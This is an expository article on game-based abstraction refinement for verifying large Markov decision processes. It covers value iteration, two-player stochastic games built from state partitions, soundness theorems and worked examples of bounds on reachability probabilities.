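# Game-based abstraction refinement for verifying large Markov decision processes

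## What is being checked, and why the models grow too large

Game-based abstraction refinement is a method for verifying systems that combine choice with chance, when the model of the system has too many states to examine one by one. Verifying such a system means computing a probability that accounts for every way the choices might go, such as the highest probability that a network protocol ever ends in an error state. The method merges the model's states into groups, lets a second player in a game resolve the resulting uncertainty, and solves the game to get a lower and an upper bound on the probability. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits some of the groups and solves a new game. The method belongs to probabilistic model checking, the branch of formal verification in which software works out whether, or with what probability, a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour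 meets a precisely stated requirement.

### Choice, chance and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, including a starting state, and one or more actions available in each state. Each action is a probability distribution over next states. At each step of a run, an action is chosen, and the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. In one square the robot can head east or southeast, and if it heads east it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

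The choices in a Markov decision process need not be made by an agent pursuing a goal. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a consensus protocol in which several processes flip coins and update a shared counter until they all agree on one of two outcomes. The model assigns probabilities to the coin flips, but it leaves the order in which the processes reach the counter as a choice, because the designer does not know that order and has no sound basis for assigning it probabilities.

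A policy is a rule that makes every choice in an MDP. (Older papers say adversary, scheduler or strategy.) In general it may look at the whole history of the run and may toss coins of its own. Once a policy σ is in place only chance remains, so every event has a definite probability, and in particular there is a probability of ever reaching a target set of states *F* from a state *s*. Write this as $p^{\sigma}_s(F)$. Different policies give different values, and model checkers compute the two extremes:

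$$p^{\min}_s(F) = \inf_{\sigma} p^{\sigma}_s(F), \qquad p^{\max}_s(F) = \sup_{\sigma} p^{\sigma}_s(F).$$

The meaning of the minimum and maximum reachability probabilities depends on whether the target set *F* contains states to avoid or states to reach. If *F* contains the failure states, the maximum is the highest failure probability under any policy, so a maximum of 0.001 means that no policy fails in more than one run in a thousand. The minimum is then the lowest failure probability that a controller could achieve. If *F* contains the goal states, the maximum is the success probability of the best policy, and the minimum is the success probability guaranteed under every policy. In their 2021 review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use "verification" for questions about all policies and "strategy synthesis" for questions about finding one good policy.

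### Computing the two probabilities

The standard procedure is value iteration. It begins with a crude guess for every state and improves the guess by looking one step ahead, over and over. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, state it in the following form. States in *F* have the value 1 throughout. Every other state starts at 0, and at step *n* its value becomes

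$$p^{\min,(n)}_s = \min_{\mu \in Steps(s)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, p^{\min,(n-1)}_{s'}, \qquad p^{\max,(n)}_s = \max_{\mu \in Steps(s)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, p^{\max,(n-1)}_{s'},$$

where *Steps(s)* is the set of distributions available in *s*. After *n* steps the number attached to a state is the lowest (or highest) probability of reaching the target within *n* moves, and as *n* grows the numbers converge to the true minimum and maximum.

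An example is a machine with two working states, *sound* and *worn*, and two states that end the run, *finished* and *failed*, where *failed* is the target. A sound machine has one action, which leads to *finished* with probability 0.8 and to *worn* with probability 0.2. A worn machine has two actions. Continuing the job leads to *finished* or *failed* with probability 0.5 each, while repairing the machine leads to *sound* with probability 0.9 and to *failed* with probability 0.1.

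| Step | Minimum, *sound* | Minimum, *worn* | Maximum, *sound* | Maximum, *worn* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 0.0244 | 0.122 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At step 1, the values for a worn machine are 0.5 if it presses on and 0.1 if it is repaired, so the maximum is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.1. At step 2, these values carry back to *sound*, one move earlier, where the maximum becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the minimum 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At step 3, repair becomes slightly worse, at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, because a repaired machine can wear out again. The maximum has already settled, while the minimum is still rising towards its limit.

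One of the policies behind the two limits always repairs the machine, and the other never does. Neither uses the machine's history or chooses actions at random. More generally, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state are enough to attain the best reachability probability in any finite MDP, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recalls, and the same holds for the worst.

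Value iteration can stop too early. Tools commonly stop when one more step changes the values by less than some tolerance, but a small change does not imply that the values are close to their limit. Suppose a state leads to the target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of eventually reaching the target is 1, but the first step raises the value from 0 to 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the computation stops and returns 0.001. Hensel and colleagues therefore count standard value iteration among the methods that are "strictly speaking unsound", and researchers have since developed variants with guaranteed error bounds.

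Linear programming can compute both probabilities in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Most tools use value iteration instead. It can need exponentially many steps in the worst case, but according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming solvers on the usual verification benchmarks. The computation becomes difficult in practice because the MDP itself can be very large.

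### How the states multiply

A modeller describes a large MDP by declaring variables and rules for how they change, rather than by listing its states. Each state is one combination of the variables' values. The number of combinations is the product of the sizes of the variables' ranges, which grows exponentially with the number of variables (*Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, 2026). Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) states. Value iteration stores at least one number per state, so at eight bytes per number it needs at least 80 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. An eleventh variable with ten values raises this to 800 gigabytes. Model checkers slow down badly once the model no longer fits in memory, and *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026)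 calls the size of the state space a long-standing bottleneck.

The product of the variables' ranges is only an upper limit on the number of states, since a system may never reach some of the combinations. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Their program has variables for the four trees (zero to four fruits each), the raven (six positions), the dice (seven values) and the turn (two phases). These allow 52,500 combinations, of which the game can reach 22,469. Leaving out unreachable combinations makes the model smaller but doesn't stop its exponential growth. A smaller version of the game, with two trees, two fruits on each and a raven that starts closer, has 90 states.

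Protocol models grow in the same way. Zeroconf is a protocol by which a device joining a local network picks an address for itself and asks the other devices whether it is taken. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) uses a model of Zeroconf as its case study. The model has 26,121 states for a network with 4 existing hosts and 32 addresses, 432,185 for 8 hosts and 32 addresses, and 838,905 for 8 hosts and 64 addresses. Each additional host adds two message channels, each with its own status, address and clock.

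One way to handle a large model is to store it compactly. For the board game, Storm can store the 44,954 transitions as a decision diagram (a graph that shares repeated structure) with 946 nodes. But how well a diagram compresses a model depends on how regular the model is. The other way is to reduce the number of states.

### Merging states

To merge states is to choose a partition: a division of the states into disjoint groups, so that every state is in exactly one. Each group is an abstract state, and the original MDP is the concrete model. The distributions have to follow. If an action leads to several states in the same group, their probabilities add up, and the result is the lifted distribution,

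$$\overline{\mu}(S_i) = \sum_{s \in S_i} \mu(s)$$

for each group $S_i$. For the machine above, put *sound* and *worn* into one group, "working", and leave the two endings by themselves. The only action of a sound machine lifts to 0.2 working and 0.8 finished. Repairing a worn one lifts to 0.9 working and 0.1 failed. Pressing on stays as it was.

States can sometimes be merged without changing the probabilities. This happens when the partition is a probabilistic bisimulation, meaning that the target set is made up of whole groups and any two states in the same group offer exactly the same set of lifted distributions. Two such states behave identically at the level of groups over any number of steps, so each group can be replaced by a single state. For example, in a workshop with two identical machines, "left worn, right sound" and "left sound, right worn" can share a group if all that matters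 is whether some machine fails. In the board game, every fruit is equally likely on the dice, so it makes no difference which tree has three fruits left and which has one. Volk and colleagues report that bisimulation cuts that model's state space by 95%.

That good result depends on the game being very symmetrical. Bisimulation merges only states that behave exactly alike, so a difference in the fourth decimal place of one probability is enough to keep two states separate. A substantial reduction therefore usually requires grouping states that behave differently and choosing which differences to ignore. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for instance, divides the states according to the parts of the variables that cause the property to hold or fail.

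Merging states that differ creates uncertainty. Someone who knows only that the machine is working does not know whether it has one action or two, or what they lead to. This uncertainty cannot be treated as chance, because there is no fixed probability that a working machine is sound (it depends on the policy and the history), or as a choice in the concrete model, because the operator does not decide whether the machine is sound. The central idea of game-based abstraction is to let a separate player resolve it.

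### Two players and chance

A turn-based stochastic game can include such a player. Kattenbelt and colleagues define it as a directed graph with three kinds of vertex, and a token moves along the edges. Player 1 picks the next edge at player 1 vertices and player 2 picks it at player 2 vertices. At probabilistic vertices, the next edge is drawn from a probability distribution. An MDP is the special case in which player 2 has no vertices. The 2021 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives the example of a human operator who tells a robot to go east or west. The robot then decides whether to go fast or slowly, and the outcome of the move depends on chance.

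A strategy is to a player what a policy is to an MDP. With a strategy σ₁ for player 1 and σ₂ for player 2 in place, only chance is left, and there is a definite probability $p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F)$ of reaching the target *F* from the vertex *v*. Now suppose that player 1 wants to reach the target and player 2 wants to prevent it. The value of the game is the probability that player 1 can secure against every reply:

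$$\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F) = \inf_{\sigma_2}\sup_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F).$$

On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 responds; on the right side, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal by a theorem, so the game has a single value and neither player gains by seeing the other's strategy in advance.

As in MDPs, each player has an optimal strategy for reachability that is pure (no coin tosses) and memoryless (the move depends only on the current vertex). In a finite game, such a strategy is a list with one move per vertex, so there are finitely many of them. An iteration much like the one for MDPs computes the value.

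### Where the method came from

The approach follows earlier work on systems without probabilities, for which abstraction refinement had become one of the most effective remedies for state explosion by the early 2000s. The verifier builds a small abstract model by dropping details that seem irrelevant to the property. If the property holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the concrete system. Otherwise, the checker produces a counterexample, a run that violates the property, and tests whether the concrete system can perform it. If it can, the system has a fault. If the run is spurious, meaning that it exists only because the abstraction merged states, the verifier uses it to choose which dropped detail to put back, then repeats the process.

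Probabilities complicate this scheme in two ways. First, the answer is typically a number rather than yes or no, so it is no longer obvious what makes an abstract model correct. Second, a single bad run is usually not enough to refute the claim that bad runs have a total probability of at most 0.01. A counterexample is then a set of runs, possibly infinite, whose total probability exceeds 0.01. In 2001, D'Argenio and colleagues built a refinement procedure in which the abstraction was itself an MDP. Merging states can only add choices to such a model, so the procedure gives a lower bound on the true minimum and an upper bound on the true maximum, but no upper bound on the minimum or lower bound on the maximum. This suits models without choices, where the minimum and maximum coincide and the two bounds enclose the true value. For an MDP whose minimum and maximum are far apart, the procedure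 gives no way to tell whether a wide range comes from the system or from careless grouping of states.

The 2006 conference paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues answered this by keeping the two sources of choice apart. The abstraction is a stochastic game in which one player, the abstraction player, picks which concrete state of a group the system is in, and the other, the MDP player, makes the choices that exist in the concrete model. Solving the game gives lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and the maximum. The user still had to supply the partition, and the paper explicitly left aside how to find a good one. The 2010 framework, which the three developed with Mark Kattenbelt, automated the refinement. It uses the gap between a lower and an upper bound to measure how good the abstraction is, and the players' strategies to decide which groups to split, and it keeps refining until the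 gap is smaller than an error that the user sets in advance.

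## Turning a partition of the states into a two-player game

The game is built from an MDP and a partition of its states, and each round simulates one step of the MDP. A round begins with a token on an abstract state. The abstraction player picks a concrete state from that abstract state, and the MDP player picks an action available in that concrete state. The token then moves to an abstract state drawn at random from the action's lifted distribution, and a new round begins.

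The abstraction player goes first because the MDP player stands in for a policy, and a policy in the concrete model chooses actions based on the current state. (The menu-based game, a variant that takes less computation, reverses the order.) All of the method's loss of precision comes from the chance step, which records only the group of the state reached. In the next round, the abstraction player can pick any state in that group, not just the one reached.

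### The definition

Kwiatkowska and colleagues gave the formal definition in 2006, and Kattenbelt and colleagues restated it in a slightly more general form in 2010. For each state *s* of the MDP, collect the lifted distributions of its actions into a set:

$$\overline{Steps}(s) = \{\, \overline{\mu} \mid \mu \in Steps(s) \,\}.$$

For a partition $P = \{S_1, \dots, S_n\}$ of the state space *S*, the game has three sets of vertices:

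$$V_1 = P, \qquad V_2 = \{\, \overline{Steps}(s) \mid s \in S \,\}, \qquad V_p = \{\, \overline{\mu} \mid \mu \in Steps(s),\ s \in S \,\}.$$

The abstraction player moves at the vertices in $V_1$, which are the groups of states. The MDP player moves at the vertices in $V_2$, which are sets of lifted distributions. The vertices in $V_p$ are single lifted distributions, and the next move from them is random. Each group $S_i$ has an edge to $\overline{Steps}(s)$ for every state *s* in $S_i$, and each set has an edge to every distribution in it. From a distribution $\overline{\mu}$, play moves to group $S_j$ with probability $\overline{\mu}(S_j)$. Play starts at the group that contains the initial state of the MDP.

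Under this definition, a vertex of the MDP player is a set of lifted distributions, so the abstraction player, strictly speaking, picks such a set rather than a state. Several concrete states may have the same set, but we can still say that the abstraction player picks a state, because states with the same set offer the MDP player the same options.

The 2010 version also covers rewards, which are numbers attached to actions, such as the time or energy an action takes. A model checker can use them to compute expected totals, for example the expected time until a protocol finishes. The 2006 definition required states with the same lifted choices to have the same rewards. Kattenbelt and colleagues removed that condition by pairing each lifted distribution with its reward, so two actions with the same lifted distribution but different rewards stay separate.

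### A five-state example

An example MDP has the initial state a1, two further working states a2 and a3, and two end states, goal and fail, which the system never leaves. In each working state the system can try to finish. In a1 and a2 it can also put off the attempt and move on.

| State | "Try" leads to | "Move" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | goal 0.5, fail 0.5 | a2 |
| a2 | goal 0.8, fail 0.2 | a3 |
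| a3 | goal 0.2, fail 0.8 | (not available) |

The target state is goal. From a1, trying at once succeeds with probability 0.5, and moving once and then trying succeeds with probability 0.8. Moving twice leads to a3, where the only option is to try, which succeeds with probability 0.2. The minimum probability of reaching goal from a1 is therefore 0.2, and the maximum is 0.8.

We now put the three working states into one group, A = {a1, a2, a3}, and leave goal and fail in groups of their own. Every "try" keeps its probabilities, since goal and fail are still separate. Both "move" actions lift to the same distribution, which returns the token to A with probability 1. The whole game is as follows.

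| Token on | Abstraction player picks | MDP player then chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | goal 0.5, fail 0.5; or back to A |
| A | a2 | goal 0.8, fail 0.2; or back to A |
| A | a3 | goal 0.2, fail 0.8 (only option) |
| {goal} | goal | stay in {goal} (only option) |
| {fail} | fail | stay in {fail} (only option) |

### Why the game is usually smaller than the MDP

This game has 14 vertices: three groups, five sets of choices and six distinct distributions. The original MDP has five states and seven distributions. The two "move" actions became one, which removed a distribution, and the groups added three vertices. Each working state has its own vertex because no two of them have the same lifted choices.

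The result changes if the example is extended to a corridor of a thousand working states. "Move" leads from each state to the next, except in the last state, which has no "move". "Try" succeeds with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the position. If all thousand states form one group, every "move" lifts to the same distribution, so the states that have a "move" differ at the level of groups only in which of the three "try" distributions they offer. These states give at most three sets of choices, and the last state adds a fourth. The MDP player therefore has at most four vertices in this group, however long the corridor is.

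In general, all states with the same lifted choices collapse into one vertex. States in different groups can also share a vertex, because a vertex of the MDP player does not include the group it came from. The size of the game therefore depends on the number of groups and the number of different ways states behave at the level of groups. If the partition is a probabilistic bisimulation, every group has exactly one set of choices, so the abstraction player has no decisions to make. A tool can save more memory by leaving most vertices implicit. Because the three types of vertex strictly alternate, the tool only needs to store the groups, the lifted distributions leaving each group, and how these distributions are bundled into sets.

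In the concrete model of the Zeroconf protocol, each state records which of 32 or 64 addresses the joining device has picked. The partition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote by hand in 2006 keeps only whether that address is free or already in use. For a broadcast in progress, it keeps the time since the broadcast began, the type of address in the message and the number of hosts still to receive it, but not which ones. With 8 hosts and 64 addresses, the MDP has 838,905 states and 2,439,600 transitions, while the game has 881 abstract states and 1,850 transitions. Doubling the number of addresses from 32 to 64 does not change the size of the game, and each additional host adds 24 or 48 abstract states.

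Such savings depend on the partition. *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, describes the worst case for models written as programs, in which the states of a group enable many different combinations of commands. If all the sets of lifted choices differ, the game has one vertex for every concrete state, and building and solving it can take a great deal of computation.

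### What a single merged player would lose

A simpler alternative uses a single player, who chooses in each group among all the lifted actions of all the states in that group. The result is an ordinary MDP, which standard tools can solve. D'Argenio and colleagues' 2001 procedure refines abstractions of this type, which Dehnert and colleagues call MDP quotients.

In the example, the merged player has four actions in group A: the three attempts and "move". Choosing "move" forever gives probability 0 of reaching the goal, and choosing a2's attempt gives 0.8. The true minimum and maximum both lie in [0, 0.8], and the merged model gives no tighter bounds on either.

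The game yields four numbers, one for each combination of what the two players want:

- Both players minimise. The abstraction player picks a1 in every round and the MDP player answers with "move", so the token never leaves A. The probability is 0, a lower bound on the minimum.
- The MDP player minimises and the abstraction player maximises. If the MDP player moves whenever it can, the token leaves A only when the abstraction player picks a3, where the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. The abstraction player can do no better than that, and it can always pick a3, so the upper bound on the minimum is 0.2.
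- The MDP player maximises and the abstraction player minimises. By always trying, the MDP player secures at least 0.2. By always picking a3, the abstraction player holds it to 0.2, which is a lower bound on the maximum.
- Both players maximise. They settle on a2 and "try", and the upper bound on the maximum is 0.8.

The minimum therefore lies in [0, 0.2] and the maximum in [0.2, 0.8]. The two outer bounds, 0 and 0.8, are the same as the merged player's because two players with the same goal act as one. The game adds the two inner bounds, which appear only when the players oppose each other. Published examples show the same pattern, with the merged player's single interval covering both the minimum and the maximum.

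| Example | True minimum | Merged player | Game, for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-state MDP | 0.2 | [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.2] |
| Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006 | 0.789 | [0.7, 1] | [0.7, 0.889] |
| Kattenbelt and colleagues | 0.15 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Dehnert and colleagues | 0.2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.2] |

These models are illustrative examples with only a handful of states, so the table doesn't show how large the improvement will be on a real system. The inner bounds matter most when the minimum and the maximum are far apart, and Kattenbelt and colleagues describe the extreme case. If the minimum lies in, say, [0, 0.01] and the maximum in [0.99, 1], the abstraction is excellent, but a single interval covering both quantities has to stretch from 0 to 1, as it might for a useless abstraction.

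If an MDP has no choices of its own, the simpler model works just as well. The MDP player would have only one option everywhere, so the game's inner bounds would add no information.

### Where the zero comes from

The true minimum is 0.2 in all three working states, so a lower bound of 0 is an artefact of the abstraction. It arises when the abstraction player picks a1 and the MDP player chooses "move". In the concrete model the system would now be in a2, but the game records only that the token is back in A. The abstraction player can therefore pick a1 again, and the players can repeat these choices for ever. In the concrete model "move" is available at most twice in a row, after which the system is in a3 and has to try. The endless loop is spurious behaviour, because each step is possible from some state in the group but no run of the MDP combines the steps in this way.

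The loop remains in the game for the same reason as in the merged model, since the lower bound on the minimum assumes that the two players cooperate. The second player limits which bounds spurious behaviour can affect, but does not remove that behaviour.

The interval for the maximum, [0.2, 0.8], is three times as wide as the one for the minimum, but no narrower interval would be correct. Bounds for a group must hold for every state in it, and the true maximum is 0.8 in a1 and a2 but 0.2 in a3. The width comes from grouping states with different values, while the width of the interval for the minimum comes from not recording exactly which state the system is in.

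With the same three groups, no method that keeps one number per group can make a single step more exact. Dehnert and colleagues note that the game represents the "best transformer" for its partition, a term from program analysis. The most precise single step gives every concrete state its group's number, performs one step of value iteration on the concrete MDP, and then keeps the lowest (or highest) result within each group. One round of the game performs exactly this calculation. The game can still be inexact over many steps, because after each step it keeps only the group and discards which concrete state was reached. The spurious loop comes entirely from this repeated loss of information.

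### Two theorems

The five-state MDP is small enough to check by hand. For larger ones, the method needs a guarantee that the four numbers always enclose the true values. Let *F* be the target set and suppose that *F* is one of the groups. Write σ₁ for a strategy of the abstraction player and σ₂ for one of the MDP player. Then for every group *v* and every concrete state *s* in *v*,

$$\inf_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F) \;\le\; p^{\min}_s(F) \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F),$$

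$$\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F) \;\le\; p^{\max}_s(F) \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_v(F).$$

This soundness theorem holds for any partition that meets the condition on *F*. Without that condition, a group could contain both target and non-target states, and it would be unclear whether a token in that group had reached the target. The same inequalities hold for expected rewards.

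Call a partition *P* finer than *P′* if every group of *P* lies inside a group of *P′*. By the second theorem, each of the four bounds from the game on *P* is then at least as tight, for every state, as the corresponding bound from the game on *P′*. In the example, giving a1 its own group raises the lower bound on its maximum from 0.2 to 0.5, because the MDP player can now rely on the attempt in a1. The interval for its minimum stays at [0, 0.2], because a2 and a3 still share a group and "move" can still loop there.

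Kattenbelt and colleagues prove the second theorem and derive the first from it. They compare the games built on two partitions, one finer than the other, by mapping each vertex of the finer game to a vertex of the coarser one. A group maps to the coarser group that contains it. A distribution maps to the one obtained by adding together the probabilities of groups that the coarser partition merges, and a set of distributions maps to the set of their images. Edges map to edges, so every play of the finer game maps to a play of the coarser game, and one reaches the target exactly when the other does.

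Strategies carry over as well. Suppose both players have fixed their strategies in the finer game. In the coarser game, after a play ω′, let the player whose turn it is go to the vertex *v′* with probability

$$\frac{Prob(\omega' v')}{Prob(\omega')},$$

where *Prob* is the probability that the finer game, under the original strategies, produces a play whose image begins with the sequence in brackets. This is an ordinary conditional probability. If an action leads with probability 0.3 to one state and with probability 0.1 to another, and the coarser partition merges the two, then the abstraction player of the coarser game picks the first state three times out of four. (This is why the proof needs strategies that toss coins, although the optimal ones never do.) With these strategies, the coarser game reaches the target with the same probability as the finer one.

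Two cooperating players can therefore achieve in the coarser game anything they can achieve in the finer one. They can push the probability at least as low and at least as high, so the two outer bounds from the coarser game are no tighter than those from the finer game.

The inner bounds involve an opponent and take one more step. In the finer game, the MDP player can copy any of its strategies from the coarser game. It maps the play so far to the coarser game, finds the distribution the coarser strategy would choose there, and picks an available distribution with that image. One always exists, because both distributions come from an action of the same concrete state. Any outcome the abstraction player can achieve against the copy, it can also achieve against the original strategy in the coarser game. The copy's worst case is therefore at least as good as the original's, so the MDP player's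 guarantee cannot get weaker when the partition gets finer.

Soundness now needs only the partition in which every state is its own group. In its game, the abstraction player has one option at every vertex, so the game is the MDP with some redundant vertices, and its four bounds are the true minimum and maximum. This partition is finer than any other, so by the second theorem the bounds from any other partition are no tighter and therefore enclose the true values.

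The technical report that Kwiatkowska and colleagues published with the 2006 paper proves soundness more directly. It maps runs of the MDP to plays of the game and uses the same conditional probabilities to turn each policy into a pair of strategies. This immediately gives the outer bounds. For the inner bounds, the report relies in one line on the existence of optimal memoryless strategies, and the 2010 copying argument supplies the missing step.

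Copying also turns a strategy from the game into a policy for the real system. In the example, the MDP player keeps the probability at or below 0.2 by moving whenever it can and trying only when it must. In the concrete MDP, this rule moves from a1 to a2 to a3 and then tries, reaching the goal with probability exactly 0.2. The rule "always try" guarantees a probability of at least 0.2, and from a1 it achieves 0.5.

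### Choosing the first partition

The theorems hold for any partition that keeps the target states separate from the rest. In all their experiments, Kattenbelt and colleagues start with three groups: the initial states, the target states, and everything else. The initial states get their own group because the question is usually about them, and a group's bounds have to cover all its members. For instance, as long as a1 shares a group with a3, the lower bound on a1's maximum cannot rise above 0.2, however the other states are grouped.

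A start this coarse can produce very loose bounds. For the five-state MDP, the recipe gives the groups {a1}, {goal} and {a2, a3, fail}. A failed attempt now returns the token to the third group, where the abstraction player can allow another attempt by picking a2 or a3. With unlimited attempts, the token reaches the goal with probability 1. The interval for the minimum becomes [0, 1], which rules out nothing, and the interval for the maximum becomes [0.5, 1]. Giving fail its own group restores the intervals to [0, 0.2] and [0.5, 0.8]. States that cannot reach the target are therefore worth separating at the start when the modeller can identify them easily. Otherwise, refinement has to split them off.

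## Solving the game and reading its four bounds

The soundness theorem gives four bounds for every group. The players cooperate in the two outer bounds and oppose each other in the two inner ones.

### An update rule for each bound

Value iteration can compute all four. It keeps one number $x_v$ per group, which is always 1 for the target and starts at 0 for every other group. Each pass looks one round of the game ahead. If the MDP player picks the action μ, the token lands in group *v′* with probability $\overline{\mu}(v')$, so the pick is worth the average

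$$E_\mu(x) = \sum_{v'} \overline{\mu}(v')\, x_{v'}.$$

The new number for *v* depends on which players are minimising and which are maximising.

| Bound | Abstraction player | MDP player | New value of $x_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, on the minimum | minimises | minimises | $\min_{s \in v} \min_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(x)$ |
| Upper, on the minimum | maximises | minimises | $\max_{s \in v} \min_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(x)$ |
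| Lower, on the maximum | minimises | maximises | $\min_{s \in v} \max_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(x)$ |
| Upper, on the maximum | maximises | maximises | $\max_{s \in v} \max_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(x)$ |

In the soundness theorem, the lower bound on the maximum has "sup" before "inf", while its update rule has "min" before "max". Swapping the order in the theorem would not change the value. The order in the update rule matters because it is the order of moves within a round, and the MDP player's actions depend on the state that the abstraction player has picked.

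In the five-state example, the group A contains a1, a2 and a3. "Try" ends the run, so it is worth 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the state. "Move" returns the token to A, so it is worth the current number for A, written *x* below.

| Bound | Rule for A | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, on the minimum | min(0.5, *x*, 0.8, *x*, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper, on the minimum | max(min(0.5, *x*), min(0.8, *x*), 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
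| Lower, on the maximum | min(max(0.5, *x*), max(0.8, *x*), 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper, on the maximum | max(0.5, *x*, 0.8, *x*, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When a1 is in its own group, computing the upper bound on its maximum takes two passes. The bound is 0.5 after the first pass, which counts only a1's own attempt, and 0.8 after the second, which also takes into account the value of the group {a2, a3}.

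### Two of the four are ordinary MDP problems

When both players minimise, or both maximise, the game reduces to the MDP of the single merged player, so linear programming can solve it. For the upper bound on the maximum, the program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_v \ge E_\mu(x) \ \text{ for every action } \mu \text{ of every state in } v,$$

with $x_F = 1$ and no $x_v$ below 0. In the example the constraints on A are $x_A \ge 0.5$, $x_A \ge 0.8$, $x_A \ge 0.2$ and, from "move", the empty condition $x_A \ge x_A$. The smallest solution is 0.8.

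The two inner bounds have no such program. For the upper bound on the minimum, the MDP player picks the worst action for its opponent, so $x_v$ only has to be at least as large as *one* of each state's values $E_\mu(x)$. This either-or condition is not linear.

### Which bound settles which claim

Requirements usually compare a probability with a threshold *p*. Each of the four common forms has one bound that can prove it and another that can refute it.

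| Claim | Proved if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| No policy reaches *F* with probability above *p* | upper bound on the maximum ≤ *p* | lower bound on the maximum > *p* |
| Some policy reaches *F* with probability at least *p* | lower bound on the maximum ≥ *p* | upper bound on the maximum < *p* |
| Every policy reaches *F* with probability at least *p* | lower bound on the minimum ≥ *p* | upper bound on the minimum < *p* |
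| Some policy reaches *F* with probability at most *p* | upper bound on the minimum ≤ *p* | lower bound on the minimum > *p* |

A bound with cooperating players is enough to prove a claim about all policies. If *F* contains the failure states, the usual safety requirement is the one in the first row, and proving it does not require the game. Refuting it requires showing that some policy fails too often. A bound with cooperating players cannot show this, because the players may rely on spurious behaviour such as the endless loop in the example. Refuting a claim about all policies, or proving that a good policy exists, therefore takes a bound from the game with opposed players.

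If neither condition holds, the abstraction is too coarse to decide the claim. In the example, every policy does reach the goal with probability at least 0.1, but the abstraction can't establish this because its interval for the minimum probability, [0, 0.2], contains 0.1. If the threshold were 0.3, the same interval would refute the claim.

### Turning a strategy into a policy

The inner bounds come with a policy that backs them up. The solver records which lifted distribution the MDP player picks at each of its vertices, that is, for each set of choices. To act in a concrete state *s*, a controller then:

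1. lifts the actions of *s* to find its set of choices;
2. looks up the distribution recorded for that set;
3. takes any action of *s* that lifts to this distribution.

For the corridor of a thousand working states in a single group, the record has at most four entries for that group.

By the copying argument, a policy extracted from the lower bound on the maximum probability reaches the target with probability at least that bound, and one extracted from the upper bound on the minimum reaches it with probability at most that bound.

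The cooperative bounds give no such guarantee. In the example, the policy behind the lower bound of 0 on the minimum reaches the goal with probability 0.2.

Breaking ties wrongly can also produce a bad policy. Once the upper bound on the maximum has converged, "try" and "move" are both worth 0.8 in a2, but a player who always picks "move" never reaches the goal. The same can happen with the lower bound on the maximum in larger games. The solver can avoid this by recording a choice during the iteration and replacing it only when another choice becomes strictly better. In a2, it records "try" in the first pass, when "move" is still worth 0, and keeps it.

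### Stopping too early

Value iteration starts at 0 and its values never decrease, so they never exceed their limit. Apart from rounding errors, a lower bound is therefore valid however early the iteration stops. An upper bound is valid only if the iteration has converged, which the usual stopping test does not guarantee.

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.001 at each step, finishes its work with probability 0.001 and otherwise carries on. It fails in half of all runs. The iteration gives 0.001 after the first pass and 0.001998 after the second. The change is below a tolerance of 0.001, so the iteration stops and the tool reports an "upper bound" of about 0.002. The machine would wrongly pass a requirement that it fail with probability at most 0.01. Kattenbelt and colleagues mention another common test, which divides the change by the current value. With the same tolerance, that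 test stops after 550 passes at 0.33, which is still too low. An upper bound that is too low also makes the gap look smaller than it is, so a refinement loop that uses the gap to decide when to stop can finish too soon.

A safer method runs a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. For the machine, the two sequences enclose the true value in [0.002, 0.998] after two passes, which shows that the computation is far from converged. The interval's width shrinks by 0.2 per cent per pass and falls below 0.01 after 2,301 passes.

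However, the second sequence can get stuck. A failed run in the example never leaves {fail}, so the number for {fail} would stay at 1. The update rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoids this by setting the number to 0 from the start wherever the target cannot be reached. Even then, three of the four sequences for A stop before reaching the exact bounds.

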